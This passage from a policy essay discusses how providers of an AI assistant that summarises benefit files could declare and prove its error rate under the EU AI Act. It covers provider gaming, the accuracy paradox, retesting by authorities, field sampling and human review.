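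| Score on a public factuality benchmark | For the model, not the assistant | Yes, if the questions are public | Yes | Little, since the questions aren't about the files | Until the model or benchmark changes |
| Share of claims that the file supports | Yes, if the splitting method is clear | Yes, with the same checker | Yes | Partly, since it misses omissions | Fairly cheap with an LLM judge |
| Calibration table for marked and unmarked claims | Yes | Yes, with newly labelled claims | Yes, for each confidence level | Only if officials act on the marks | Needs new labels after a model change |
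| Conformal bound on false claims | Yes, with the calibration files described | Yes, on similar files | Yes, over many summaries | Partly, since it can delete important facts | Can fail when files or model change |

The error rate from human graders should be the main figure for this assistant because it is the most relevant to harm, although it is expensive to update and harder to reproduce exactly than an automatic score. A calibration table would be a good addition because it helps officials decide which claims to check. A conformal bound seems less suitable because the method makes omissions more likely, and omissions cause most of the serious errors in the example.

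### Objections

Providers will tune the assistant to whatever test they have to declare. Li and colleagues expect that if regulators focus on accuracy, developers will make text more fluent and confident so that it seems accurate. If the benchmark is public, developers can also train on its questions. A test that uses freshly drawn files and graders who read them is harder to game, because the easiest way to score well is to make the assistant write better summaries.

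The provider could still lower the declared error rate by making the assistant decline every file with a foreign-language document. In the example, this would cut the serious error rate from 5.0% to 4.0%, but the office would also see in the declaration that the share of declined files had risen from 4% to 20%. The declaration would not show the office whether a summary that contains every required fact presents the applicant in a bad light. Li and colleagues call such outputs "not inaccurate", and they are not counted as errors.

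A provider could also get the 4.0% by excluding files with foreign-language documents from the intended purpose. This is sometimes a trick, but a provider that knows its assistant handles such files badly ought to exclude them. The office needs to know how much of its work the assistant still covers, which is why the strong declaration gives the share of eligible files (82%). The provider should also remain responsible for excluded files if officials will predictably ignore the exclusion. Under Article 9, it has to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It could make the assistant reject excluded files automatically.

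A provider might go further and describe the assistant as merely preparatory, so that the high-risk rules don't apply and it needs no declaration. Authorities can review that classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

#### The accuracy paradox

People tend to check a system less as it makes fewer mistakes. This tendency, called the accuracy paradox, is a problem even if the declared figure is honestly reported. Li and colleagues add that showing users an accuracy figure may itself encourage them to trust the system too much.

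Suppose an old version of the assistant makes a serious error in 5% of summaries and officials catch 80% of these errors. In 10,000 summaries, they miss 100 errors. A new version makes serious errors in only 2% of summaries, but officials now trust it and catch only 30% of them. They miss 140 errors, so the more accurate assistant leads to more wrong decisions.

The paradox can't happen in every office. If officials caught only half of the old version's errors, they missed 250, which is more than the 200 errors the new version makes in total. When the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the paradox is possible only if officials used to catch more than 60% of the errors, so it mainly threatens offices that check carefully. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument that draws on other people's studies, so they don't show how often checking falls by this much.

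Officials would notice for themselves that the assistant is usually right, so hiding the accuracy figure from them wouldn't solve the problem. It seems better to tell them how many errors to expect and where. "1 in 10 summaries of files with foreign-language documents has a serious error" gives an official a reason to open the file, which "95% accurate" does not.

#### Weak authorities and a missing threshold

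Authorities may not have the people or money to repeat many tests. The Act requires member states to give them adequate resources, including staff who understand AI. But the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that member states had been late setting up their supervision and conformity assessment frameworks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that outsiders may also have too little access to judge whether a provider chose suitable metrics.

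An authority can feasibly retest one assistant, but not hundreds of products every year. If two officers review 300 summaries and each spends ten minutes per summary, a retest takes 100 hours, plus the time to draw the files and settle disagreements. The authority can avoid most retests by reading providers' test records first, much as the FTC refuted Workado's claim without testing the detector. It would then retest only products with suspicious records or many complaints. Deployers must cooperate with authorities, so a benefits office would have to help with access to files.

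The lack of a threshold for "appropriate" accuracy is a harder problem. An authority that proves a system has a 10% rate of serious errors still has to argue that 10% is too high. But if the provider declared a rate of 5%, the authority can show that the declaration was false without needing a threshold. A precise declaration therefore gives the authority a case it can prove, even if the law stays vague about what level is acceptable. Under Article 82, the authority can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

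A provider that declares a precise 5% takes a legal risk that a provider declaring a vague "95%" partly avoids. Unless authorities also act against vague declarations, careful providers will be the easiest to catch.

### Supplements and alternatives

An independent body could hold a secret set of benefit files and test every assistant on it. Offices could then compare products directly. They can't do this when each provider picks its own files, because a 5% error rate on hard files may be better than 4% on easy ones. The Commission has to designate testing support structures under Article 84, and these might be suited to holding such a set. But results on one country's files would be weak evidence of an assistant's performance in another, and the set would need new files whenever the law changed. Providers could also learn the set's peculiarities if they could take the test repeatedly.

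Mandatory field sampling seems more promising. Suppose 40 offices each check 50 randomly chosen summaries a quarter. At ten minutes per summary, each office would spend about eight hours. Together they would check 2,000 summaries, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about one percentage point. The files never leave the offices, and the sample includes new kinds of cases as they arise. The Commission could recommend this in its guidance on monitoring plans, though that wouldn't make it mandatory.

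Field sampling can't replace the declaration, because an office choosing a new product has no field results yet. The two work well together because the declaration is a forecast that can be checked against the quarterly samples.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had listed in advance. Under Article 73, a provider that has established that its AI system caused or probably caused a serious incident must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or sooner in the gravest cases. A wrongly refused housing benefit might qualify if it breached the applicant's fundamental rights, but many wrong summaries would not. Incident reports also can't provide an error rate, because they cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

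Suppliers may know about failures in other products that use the same model. Schnurr points out that Article 73 gives them no duty of their own to help with an investigation, so the provider has to secure that help in its contract. He suggests a shared industry database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity. With such a database, the benefits office could learn about a faulty model update before its own officials ran into the problem.

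Human review is the only one of these measures that can correct a summary before it affects the applicant. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office can test whether they catch errors by planting serious errors in some training summaries. If its officials find 60% of them, and the assistant makes serious errors in 5% of summaries, about 2% of decisions will rest on a summary with an uncorrected serious error. The provider can't declare that figure in advance, because it depends on how much time the office gives its officials to read the files.
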